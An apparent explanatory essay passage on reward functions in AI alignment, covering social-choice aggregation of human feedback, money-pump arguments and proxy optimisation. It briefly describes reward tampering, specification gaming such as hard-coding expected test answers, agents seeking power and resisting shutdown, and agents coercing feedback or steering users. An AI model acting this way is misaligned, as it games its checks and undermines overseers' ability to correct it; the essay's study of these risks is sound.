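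*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, still uses the undiscounted sum. Annotators choose the more ethically appropriate of two drives, and the model scores each drive by adding up the rewards for its steps. As with the delivery schedule, a rule such as "turn the way you signalled" fits this sum only if the state records the signal.

### Pooled raters and the Borda count

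Even if every rater satisfied all the axioms, the pooled data might not reflect any sensible combination of their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. It assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each output any score. Under these conditions, the fitted scores rank outputs by their Borda count, or how often raters prefer each output to the others. With three outputs, this is equivalent to the earlier points method for Alice, Bob and Carol (two points for a first choice, one for a second).

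Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these voters' choices gives scores of about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A, which is the same order. The orders match because, at the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins, so an option with more wins must have a higher score.

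However, 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C. Pairwise majority votes don't produce an overall winner, because 12 voters prefer A to B and 15 prefer C to A, which makes a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues show that two other standard voting methods choose different winners, A and B. A developer who fits one reward model to all the data has therefore chosen a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it.

The Borda count is easy to manipulate. If two of the nine voters who put B first pretend to like C least, C drops to 23 points and B wins.

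It is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose a chatbot writes a second version of C that voters can't tell from the first. If we count a tie as half a win, B now has 37 wins and each version of C has 36.5, so C no longer wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), points out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer. It describes a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to replies that are similar to others, though someone has to decide how to measure similarity. If the two versions of C share the weight of one reply, C wins again.

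The most serious problem is that a rater's choice between two replies doesn't show how strongly the rater prefers one. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. Suppose the information is worth 10 to each of the 20% of users who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of raters choose the reply without it, so the reward model gives that reply the higher score.

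The Borda count uses an output's position in each person's ranking, where Harsanyi's weighted sum uses that person's utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. If raters split evenly between two replies, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be two groups with strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater can be enough to tell such populations apart, under some assumptions about how people choose.

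Hidden context also includes the rater's instructions. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful reply in half the pairs and the less harmful reply in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%.

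They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each reply. Judging replies by a very low score in that range instead of the average cut the rate for one such model from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This is a useful safeguard against jailbreaks, but it isn't a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, because the harshest judgements determine the result.

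### A preference that everyone shares

The Borda count does respect unanimity. If every rater prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a reward model can lose this property when it has to generalise to replies that nobody has rated. They studied models that score a reply by a weighted sum of known features, and tested them against two main axioms:

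- Pareto optimality: if every rater ranks A above B, so does the reward model.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the model can express a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it must produce that ranking.

The Bradley–Terry method and a broad family of similar methods can violate both conditions. The following example, adapted from the proof, has six replies with two features.

| Reply | Detail | Warmth |
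|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A′ | 2.9 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| B′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| C′ | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Three quarters of the raters value detail, and value warmth four times as much. The others want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. Everyone prefers C′ to C, the first group because it is warmer and the second because it is less detailed. But the best fit weights detail at 0.71 and warmth at only 0.08, so C scores higher than C′, 0.71 to 0.65.

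The cause is the 75% pattern from the start of this section. Raters split 75 to 25 on every pair except C and C′, so the best fit puts A, B and C at roughly equal distances. Giving weight to detail alone produces this spacing, and adding weight to warmth would widen only the gap between B and C. The comparison between C and C′ has little influence because their features are similar. The model also violates the majority axiom, because weights of 1 and 4 would have produced the majority's ranking exactly.

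Ge and colleagues' fix uses the Copeland score, the number of other replies that a reply beats by majority. It considers only rankings that the model can express and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it gives first place to the highest-scoring reply that can take it, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. In the example, it produces the order A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. The method satisfies both axioms and runs in polynomial time. The rule against overriding unanimous preferences has to be explicit, because Ge and colleagues also prove that no method of this linear kind can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only which reply the majority prefers in each pair.

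Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing training methods. Real reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, although Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the failure of unanimity to richer models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) relaxes the linear model and examines what is lost by imposing the axioms. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) points out that Ge and colleagues analysed the ranking of a fixed set of candidates. A reward model that respects unanimity on those candidates may still violate it on the replies a chatbot writes later.

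The axiom about unanimous preferences matters more than the one about majority preferences. It is hard to defend a reward model that overrides a preference everyone shares. But a weighted sum of utilities can also go against a majority, and in the Pell Grant example it should.

### Choosing the rule and the context

In a paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. One proposal is to have a panel rank the same replies and combine the rankings by a stated rule before fitting the reward model. Another is to predict how different kinds of people would rate a reply, then combine the predictions for a representative sample of the population. A system could also hold a simulated vote on possible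 replies each time somebody asks it a question. Conitzer and colleagues did not test these proposals. The main advantage of the proposals is that critics can see and dispute the rule for combining feedback.

Some disagreements would disappear if raters knew more about the situation. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) cite work in which annotators agreed on only about 65% of comparisons. They propose identifying the context before judging the replies. One can then combine the judgements for different contexts using a probability-weighted sum of utilities, in line with Harsanyi's theorem, instead of the Borda count.

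Both steps can go wrong. Suppose a technical reply is better than the alternative by 4 for an expert and worse by 2 for a beginner. If the two users are equally likely, the technical reply is better by 1 on average. A model that scores both cases correctly but puts the chance of an expert at only 25% will calculate 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.5 and choose the alternative. Pitis and colleagues prove that the total error is at most the error in judging replies within contexts plus the error from misjudging the contexts.

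To test the judging step, they used GPT-4 Turbo to create more than 20,000 examples in pairs, so that the better reply in one context is the worse one in the other. For instance, an essay on pineapple pizza might be for a nutrition class or a business competition. Without the context, every model does about as well as a coin toss. With it, they agreed with the intended answer this often:

| Model | Short criterion | Description of the situation |
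|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion parameters) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after training on such examples | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Human checkers agreed with at least 95% of a small sample. But the last model had trained on examples from the same source, so its results may not carry over to real users. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the model agreed with users 77.2% of the time without context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 guessed from the conversation. Agreement rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen which reply the user preferred, but a real system wouldn't know that in advance. Working out the context therefore seems harder than judging replies once the context is known.

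Earlier choices by the same user can help a reward model predict that user's preferences. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo label preferences for each. Without any profile, their model matched 52.8% of the labels on average. It matched 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. Models sometimes ignored context, however. When instructed to rate bad replies higher, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 still agreed with the ordinary preference 86.5% of the time on one dataset.

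### Doing without a single reward

Some researchers now use pairwise preferences directly instead of turning them into scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, one chatbot policy beats another if raters prefer its replies more than half the time on average. This relation can violate transitivity by running in a circle, as it does for the 23 voters, and then no reward can represent it. The method therefore looks for a policy that no other policy beats.

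For a single prompt with a few possible replies, the solution is a maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory. Halpern and colleagues cite *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), by Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues, as one source for this approach to training. With the 23 voters, the chatbot should give A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with probability only 1/11. Against A, for example, B loses by one vote and C wins by seven, so the average margin is 7/11 × (−1) + 1/11 × 7 = 0. The average margin is also zero against B and against C.

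Halpern and colleagues also compare the methods by how much average utility they can lose in the worst case. They describe a result by Gölz and colleagues for raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities between 0 and 1. The worst-case loss from fitting a reward model grows as raters react more sharply to differences in utility, while Nash learning keeps its worst-case loss as small as any method can with such data. Giving up transitivity can therefore protect average utility when nobody has measured it.

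Other projects keep rewards but use several of them. Developers can fit a separate reward model to each group of raters, or fit a set of models whose combined choices reproduce the observed disagreement. They can also adapt the reward to each user, which avoids some conflicts but may reinforce what that user already believes.

### Long tasks and checkable answers

The standard training objective in Halpern and colleagues' survey scores a whole reply once, given the prompt and any earlier conversation, and has no discount factor. Because the model's input includes all the text so far, the reward is Markov even for preferences like the café customer's.

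But if training stops at the end of each reply, everything after that point has a discount factor of 0. A student may rate a complete solution above a hint, even though the hint would have helped more on next week's exam. Comparing whole conversations would let raters take later effects into account, if the conversations were long enough to show them.

The objective also subtracts a penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour, and this conflicts with independence. Suppose two replies have equal scores and the original chatbot gives each half the time. A chatbot that keeps doing this gets no penalty, but one that always gives the same reply does. The objective therefore ranks an even mix of the two replies above always giving either one, even though it ranks those two options equally. The penalty is meant to keep training under control, not to describe what anyone wants, but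 it affects which chatbot the company ends up with.

For a maths problem with a known answer, or a program that has to pass tests, developers can replace the raters with an automatic check that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, so there are no raters' judgements to combine. If the reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the objective ranks policies by their chance of success and satisfies all the axioms of the Markov Reward Theorem. A discount factor would give the agent a reason to hurry, as it does with the reward for reaching an exit, but even a factor of 0.999 per step reduces the value of a success after 1,000 steps to 0.37 and one after 10,000 steps to less than 0.0001. Even if a designer adds such a factor to make training easier, it changes the objective so that success on long tasks has very little value.

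Such a check is a task-specific objective, like winning a game of chess. It gives a score of 0 both to an agent that reports it couldn't fix a program and to one that deletes the customer's files while trying. To rank these failures, a developer needs judgements about how bad each one is, and a reward model fitted to people's choices doesn't reliably supply them.

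## Do axioms of rationality justify the use of rewards?

When a learned reward model violates the axioms, a developer can try to repair it or can ask why anyone should obey the axioms. The theorems show only that rewards can represent preferences that satisfy the axioms. To conclude that designers should write objectives as rewards, we also need a reason why objectives should satisfy them. The usual reason is that people who violate the axioms can end up paying money for nothing.

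### Three desserts and three dollars

Alice prefers apple pie to a brownie, a brownie to cheesecake, and cheesecake to apple pie. She would pay a little over $1 for each of these improvements. She has an apple pie and $10 when a trader offers her three swaps at $1 each.

| Trade | Alice now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple pie | $10 |
| Pie for cheesecake | Cheesecake | $9 |
| Cheesecake for brownie | Brownie | $8 |
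| Brownie for pie | Apple pie | $7 |

Alice liked every trade, but she has the same pie as before and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) defends the expected utility axioms with arguments of this kind in his book *Money-Pump Arguments*.

An obvious reply is that if Alice knows all three offers in advance, she should work backwards from the last one. She would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave her with the pie and $7. She would rather have the cheesecake and $9, so she stops after the first trade and the money pump fails.

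A cleverer trader can still exploit her. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2014) describes a version by Wlodek Rabinowicz in which the trader repeats any offer the customer refuses. In each of three rounds, Alice can swap whatever she has for the dessert she prefers to it. She knows she will accept in the last two rounds, because one more swap always looks worth $1. If she refuses in the first round, she will end up with a brownie and $8. If she accepts, she will end up with the pie and $7, which she prefers. So she makes all three trades, even though she foresaw the result.

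This reasoning requires Alice to trust her own future rationality even after she has made an irrational move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find that implausible, so they use sequences in which every recommended choice ends the game. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to leave with her pie. If she stays, she can leave with a brownie instead, and if she stays again, she must choose between the pie and cheesecake. She would choose cheesecake at the end. She prefers the brownie to cheesecake, so she would take the brownie before reaching that choice. She prefers the pie to the brownie even after paying $1, so she pays now. She could have kept the pie for free by staying twice and then choosing it.

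### Which axioms do the pumps support?

Alice's preferences form a cycle, but transitivity can fail in other ways. Bob might prefer pie to a brownie and a brownie to cheesecake, yet be indifferent between pie and cheesecake. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) points out that the classic pump doesn't cover such cases. He discusses an extension by Gustafsson that replaces the three options with lotteries and adds a dominance principle, which needs its own defence.

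In his book, Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but he claims less for continuity. His arguments for the other axioms also rely on completeness.

*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, argues that the theorems people sometimes cite as proof that violating the axioms leads to losses don't prove this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they concern beliefs. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 60% would pay 60 cents for a $1 bet on each, and so pay $1.20 to win $1. This is a reason to have consistent probabilities, but it doesn't constrain what a person should want.

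Money-pump arguments don't support the fifth axiom, which makes a reward Markov, meaning that it ignores the past. The café customer who wants tea after coffee and coffee after tea violates this axiom. But she ranks whole sequences of drinks by their expected score, so she can plan ahead and never pay for a sequence that scores no better than one she could have had for free. Money-pump arguments therefore support, at most, a utility for whole histories.

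A cycle of trades may be sensible if a person cares about the trades themselves. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a diner who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another. He is wasting money if he wants a particular pizza, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth. The example illustrates a point by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that any behaviour is optimal for some preferences over complete histories. This weakens the link between money pumps and the Markov Reward Theorem, because Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over histories, and a history can include every trip the waiter makes.

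Such money pumps may also be rare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv that competition drives out traders who run them, which protects people with inconsistent preferences. The paper also cites work by the economist Modibo Camara, who found that for many utility functions, no fast method exists for making choices that obey the axioms. An agent with limited time may therefore do better with rougher rules.

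### The case for using the axioms anyway

The axioms are useful to a designer even if rationality doesn't require them. Before 2019, a designer who wrote a reward for a robot accepted restrictions that nobody had written down. Now the designer can check whether the objective depends on history, limits an average or gives one value strict priority over another, and can then add memory or choose a different form of objective. Abel and colleagues recommend this use of the theorems in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They want designers to know what they give up by using a reward and to consider other ways to state goals, but they don't ask the field to abandon rewards.

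Pitis goes further, arguing that designers should demand more consistency from agents as they become more capable. An assistant that books a flight and then cancels it wastes a fee, but an agent that keeps reversing its plans for a power grid could do serious damage. Designers should not accept such inconsistency in agents just because people are inconsistent too.

This is a good reason to want an agent that follows through on its plans, but only if its objective is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results that, for a wide range of objectives without a time limit, agents that maximise expected utility tend to seek power and resist being switched off. An agent with the wrong objective may be easier to stop if it pursues that objective inconsistently.

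### An accountant or a skydiver

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Abel and colleagues doubt that this is always possible, and mention a walk on the beach and a breakfast as experiences with no obvious common measure. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

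*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) uses the example of a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Suppose Carol has thought hard about both and doesn't prefer either. If she is indifferent, completeness holds. To find out, we raise the accountant's salary by $100 a year. Carol prefers the better-paid accounting job to the original one, so if she had been indifferent between the original job and skydiving, she would now have to prefer accounting to skydiving. But she still doesn't prefer either. She was therefore not indifferent, and completeness fails. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

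Chang concludes that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang's encyclopedia entry *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) notes that philosophers use "incommensurable" for various loosely related ideas, some of which are compatible with completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes one such kind, in which any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. A person with these values can rank everything, but their preferences violate continuity, as strict priorities on safety do.

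Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that Carol's case may show only that "better than" is vague. There may be no fact about whether skydiving is better for her, just as there may be none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Completeness could still hold as a claim about values if every way of making "better than" precise gave a complete ranking. This would not help a designer much, because Carol's judgement would not determine which of these rankings to put into the reward.

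Gustafsson argues for completeness with a money pump. Carol starts with an accounting job that pays $100 a year more than an otherwise identical one. She has no preference between the better-paid job and skydiving, so she may swap. She also has no preference between skydiving and the lower-paid accounting job, so she may swap again. She would then be doing the same job she started with for $100 less a year.

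Thornley replies that Carol can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. When someone offers her the original accounting job, she remembers that she gave up the better-paid version and refuses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Petersen has formalized this rule and shown that it protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps. They add that many decision theorists require only that it be possible to extend a person's preferences to a complete ranking without contradiction. Thornley's reply is convincing, and the rule only requires Carol to remember which offers she has refused.

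Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that part of utility theory holds without completeness. Under suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a utility function that gives a higher expected value to A whenever the person prefers A to B. But a higher expected value no longer implies a preference, because the function also assigns numbers to options that the person can't compare. If it gives skydiving 10 and accounting 9, Carol may still be unable to compare the two.

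A number that breaks a deadlock does no harm if Carol's assistant only has to pick which of two job adverts to show first, because it has to pick one anyway. But an agent that maximises expected utility will also use up resources to get the 10 instead of the 9, and it could do so by talking Carol into skydiving. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of this danger, and mention careers and the structure of society as matters on which people may be undecided.

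Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a related danger in rewards that depend on context. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 1 for completing an easy request and 0.3 for a hard one. These rewards may be sensible within each request, but an agent that adds them up across requests has a reason to steer its user towards easy ones. They suggest deliberately leaving gaps in the agent's preferences, so that it compares two courses of events only if the user makes the same requests at the same times in both. The agent would then try to do each task well but have no preference about which tasks it gets. They adapt the idea from Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist being switched off, and concede that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems.

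### Risks already borne

Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this pair of choices famous. Together, these preferences violate independence, because the second choice is the first with both probabilities of winning divided by four.

A trader can try to exploit someone who chooses this way. Bob has a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where he will receive $3,000. He pays $1 to change the second-stage prize to an 80% chance of $4,000, because he prefers the resulting 20% overall chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If he reaches the second stage, he prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, so he pays another $1 to switch back. He ends up $2 worse off than if he had kept his original ticket, or $1 worse off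 if he never reaches the second stage.

In 1989, the economist Mark Machina replied that arguments of this kind wrongly assume Bob will treat the second stage as a fresh choice. Bob cares about the whole lottery, including the 75% chance of getting nothing. When he reaches the second stage, he has already borne that risk and can still take it into account. He can therefore still see his options as a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000, and he still prefers the first. He sticks to his plan and pays only for the change he wanted, so the pump fails.

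Gustafsson devotes a chapter of his book to arguing against this policy of sticking to a plan regardless. He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. This has some appeal, because if Bob and Carol sit at the same table with the same two options, it seems odd that Bob should gamble and Carol shouldn't, only because Bob was lucky to get there. It is also unclear how far back Bob should look, since he has survived many other risks in his life.

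Critics reply that separability assumes the agent lacks the memory that would protect it. The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection to all money pumps. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on a personal website, adds that separability fails for "updateless" agents, which follow the plan that looked best at the start even after they learn more. Machina's reply is therefore stronger for machines than for people, because people find it difficult to stick to such a plan, while a designer can fix an agent's policy before switching it on.

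Bob can avoid exploitation by remembering past risks, even though his preferences violate independence. They are still dynamically consistent, meaning that his plans today agree with his choices tomorrow. The money-pump argument conflates dynamic consistency with independence. No reward can express Bob's preferences, however much memory we add to the state, because rankings by expected return always satisfy independence. Since he can avoid losses without accepting independence, a designer who wants it needs a different argument, such as that a variance penalty can oddly make an agent turn down free money.

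### Inconsistent people

Psychologists have documented many ways in which human choices depart from expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from behaving consistently in pursuit of it. Their theorem concerns the goal, so evidence of inconsistent behavior doesn't refute it. For example, someone who wants to save for a house but keeps buying shoes may still have a consistent goal.

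The reply works for weakness of will, but it doesn't cover Kahneman and Tversky's two choices. The people who made those choices were saying what they wanted, not failing to pursue a goal, and their stated preferences violate independence. Bowling and colleagues accept that their result presumes that people can express their goals rationally, but these choices cast doubt on that assumption.

If Carol's choices don't always reflect her goals, an algorithm that infers her goals from her behaviour also needs a theory of her mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices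 that follow longer thought. This would help to find a goal behind careless choices, but Carol's views about her career would still be incomplete even after careful thought.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to using preferences themselves as the basis for an AI system's objective. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. People construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and the same values may lead to different preferences in a new situation. Expected utility theory prescribes how to satisfy preferences but provides no way to judge whether those preferences are acceptable.

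They model a human decision in three steps. A person first judges the options by each relevant value, then weighs these judgements against one another as far as possible, and finally chooses. This weighing may leave some options unranked. A single reward records only the result of the weighing, so it loses the separate judgements.

They propose that AI systems follow standards that fit their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Suppose a client wants help with a tax return and would prefer to hide some income. An assistant that satisfies preferences has to weigh this wish against everyone else's, whereas one that follows the standards of a good accountant refuses to file a false return and otherwise helps as well as it can.

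This changes where the objective comes from, but the designer still has to express it in some form. A rule against false returns can be written as a penalty in a reward function, and the theorems apply to any ranking, whether it rests on someone's wishes or on professional standards. Standards also conflict, for instance when a duty to report a crime would violate a client's right to privacy, and someone then has to decide how to weigh them. The objective does typically have a different structure, because a professional standard often permits several kinds of behaviour without ranking them, as Alice did when she accepted deliveries in either order. Markov rewards handle such requests badly.

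In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) likewise criticise turning every goal directly into a reward function. They consider both people who give goals to machines and agents that set themselves tasks to explore and learn. In both cases, the structure of a goal matters, and a reward doesn't show it.

*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) counts far more kinds of norm as axioms. It describes a decision by the information available, the rule applied, and the outcome. An axiom is any statement that divides decisions into those that obey it and those that violate it. For example, an axiom might require an outcome that nobody can improve for one person without harming another, which concerns the information and the outcome. A second axiom, concerning only the rule, might require one that always produces such outcomes. A rule that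 doesn't always produce them can still do so by luck, so the same decision can obey the first axiom and violate the second.

Caring about rules as well as outcomes can lead to a paradox. Suppose a household demands that its robot follow the rule "always cook" when Alice is home and "always clean" when Bob is home. Since these demands determine what the robot must do on each occasion, a programmer might install a single rule, "cook for Alice and clean for Bob". The robot then does the right job every time but never follows either rule the household demanded. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that this paradox can't occur if the axiom concerns only the rule, or only the information and the outcome.

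Like the programmer, a reward over histories can't distinguish two rules that produce the same events, because both rules earn the same reward. Someone who cares how a decision was made must therefore record the procedure in the history, as with the draw for the concert ticket. Abramowitz and Mattei don't judge which axioms are good, but their framework is a reminder that "axiom" is only a name for a requirement, and that the five axioms behind Markov rewards need as much defence as any other requirement on an agent.

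They also point out a practical trade-off in training with human feedback. Rankings of a fixed set of replies may miss what people care about, but if people can comment in their own words, someone has to decide whether each comment should change the reward or become a strict rule.

### Simplified rewards

Even if all these objections fail and a designer's objective satisfies every axiom, so that a correct reward exists, the designer will probably write a simpler one. Neth (*Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) examines when maximising a simplified measure does harm, and argues that this is a problem for applying decision theory.

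In his example, value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. The best achievable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximises happiness alone, which leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with 3 of each, this lowers total value from 6 to 4.25.

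The loss depends on where the world starts. If it starts at 2 of each, the same maximiser raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Neth uses such cases to criticise an earlier account by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who proved that maximising the simplified measure pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, as long as features compete for resources. Whether that is a disaster depends on how low the value can go and how much the feature matters. The example that starts at 3 and 3 still shows why a theorem about the correct reward doesn't justify maximising an incorrect one, since an agent that maximised less aggressively and stayed near that starting point would have done better.

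### The reward in the proof and the reward in training

A correct reward can also fail to produce an agent that pursues the goal. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with a reward doesn't, in general, make an agent value reward. When a robot is rewarded for picking up litter, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as those for recognising litter and moving towards it. The robot ends up with habits and aims that may not match the reward function.

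Turner also writes that a reward is not best understood as a kind of utility function. This does not contradict the Markov Reward Theorem, which defines rewards as the steps of a utility, because the two claims are about different uses of the same numbers. The theorem uses a reward to measure how good a step is, while training uses it as a signal to change a network. No theorem about rewards as measures guarantees what training on them will produce.

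Turner has raised similar doubts about a common plan for building safe AI, which is to capture what people want in a training objective, train a system on it, and get the system to pursue only that objective. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a summary by the Berkeley research centre CHAI, he argues that each step involves either an unnecessary assumption or a serious and unnecessary difficulty. On this view, a designer could use a reward that doesn't express the goal at all, as long as training on it produces an agent with good aims.

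In a later post on his website, TurnTrout, Turner distinguishes two things that people call reward hacking. One is specification gaming, for example when an agent writes the expected test answers into a program. The other is reward optimisation, in which an agent wants reward for its own sake and would reliably choose a reward without the finished task over the finished task without a reward. Turner says language models often game specifications but show little sign of reward optimisation. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a model to alter its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

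That evidence is only about tampering. Turner notes that different motives can produce the same behaviour and that researchers have no reliable test to tell them apart. He has also withdrawn one of his original arguments, that an agent can't learn to want reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is. Language models have read about reward before reward-based training begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise without some special cause.

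In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes explains the gap using the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. Their brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug. But people plan using their learned sense of what is good, so they avoid the drug and never receive the reward that would correct that sense. Some people even change their own rewards to fit their values, by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. We may admire them for it, but if an agent did the same, its programmer would no longer know what it was going to pursue.

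More training can bring an agent's aims closer to its reward, but *Reward Function Design* warns that too close a fit is also dangerous if the reward contains errors. An agent rewarded for positive human feedback might learn to force people to give positive feedback. Stopping training early could prevent this, but the agent's aims would then depend on what it happened to learn first.

Byrnes also asks why a designer who had written the right motivation perfectly in code would train an agent on it instead of giving it directly to a planner, a program that searches for the best course of action. A chess program, for example, pursues a win because it searches for moves that lead to one. For a household robot, the designer would first have to find which parts of the robot's learned model of the world represent a person, or what that person wants. Byrnes regards this as one of the difficulties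 that mathematical descriptions of goals usually leave out.
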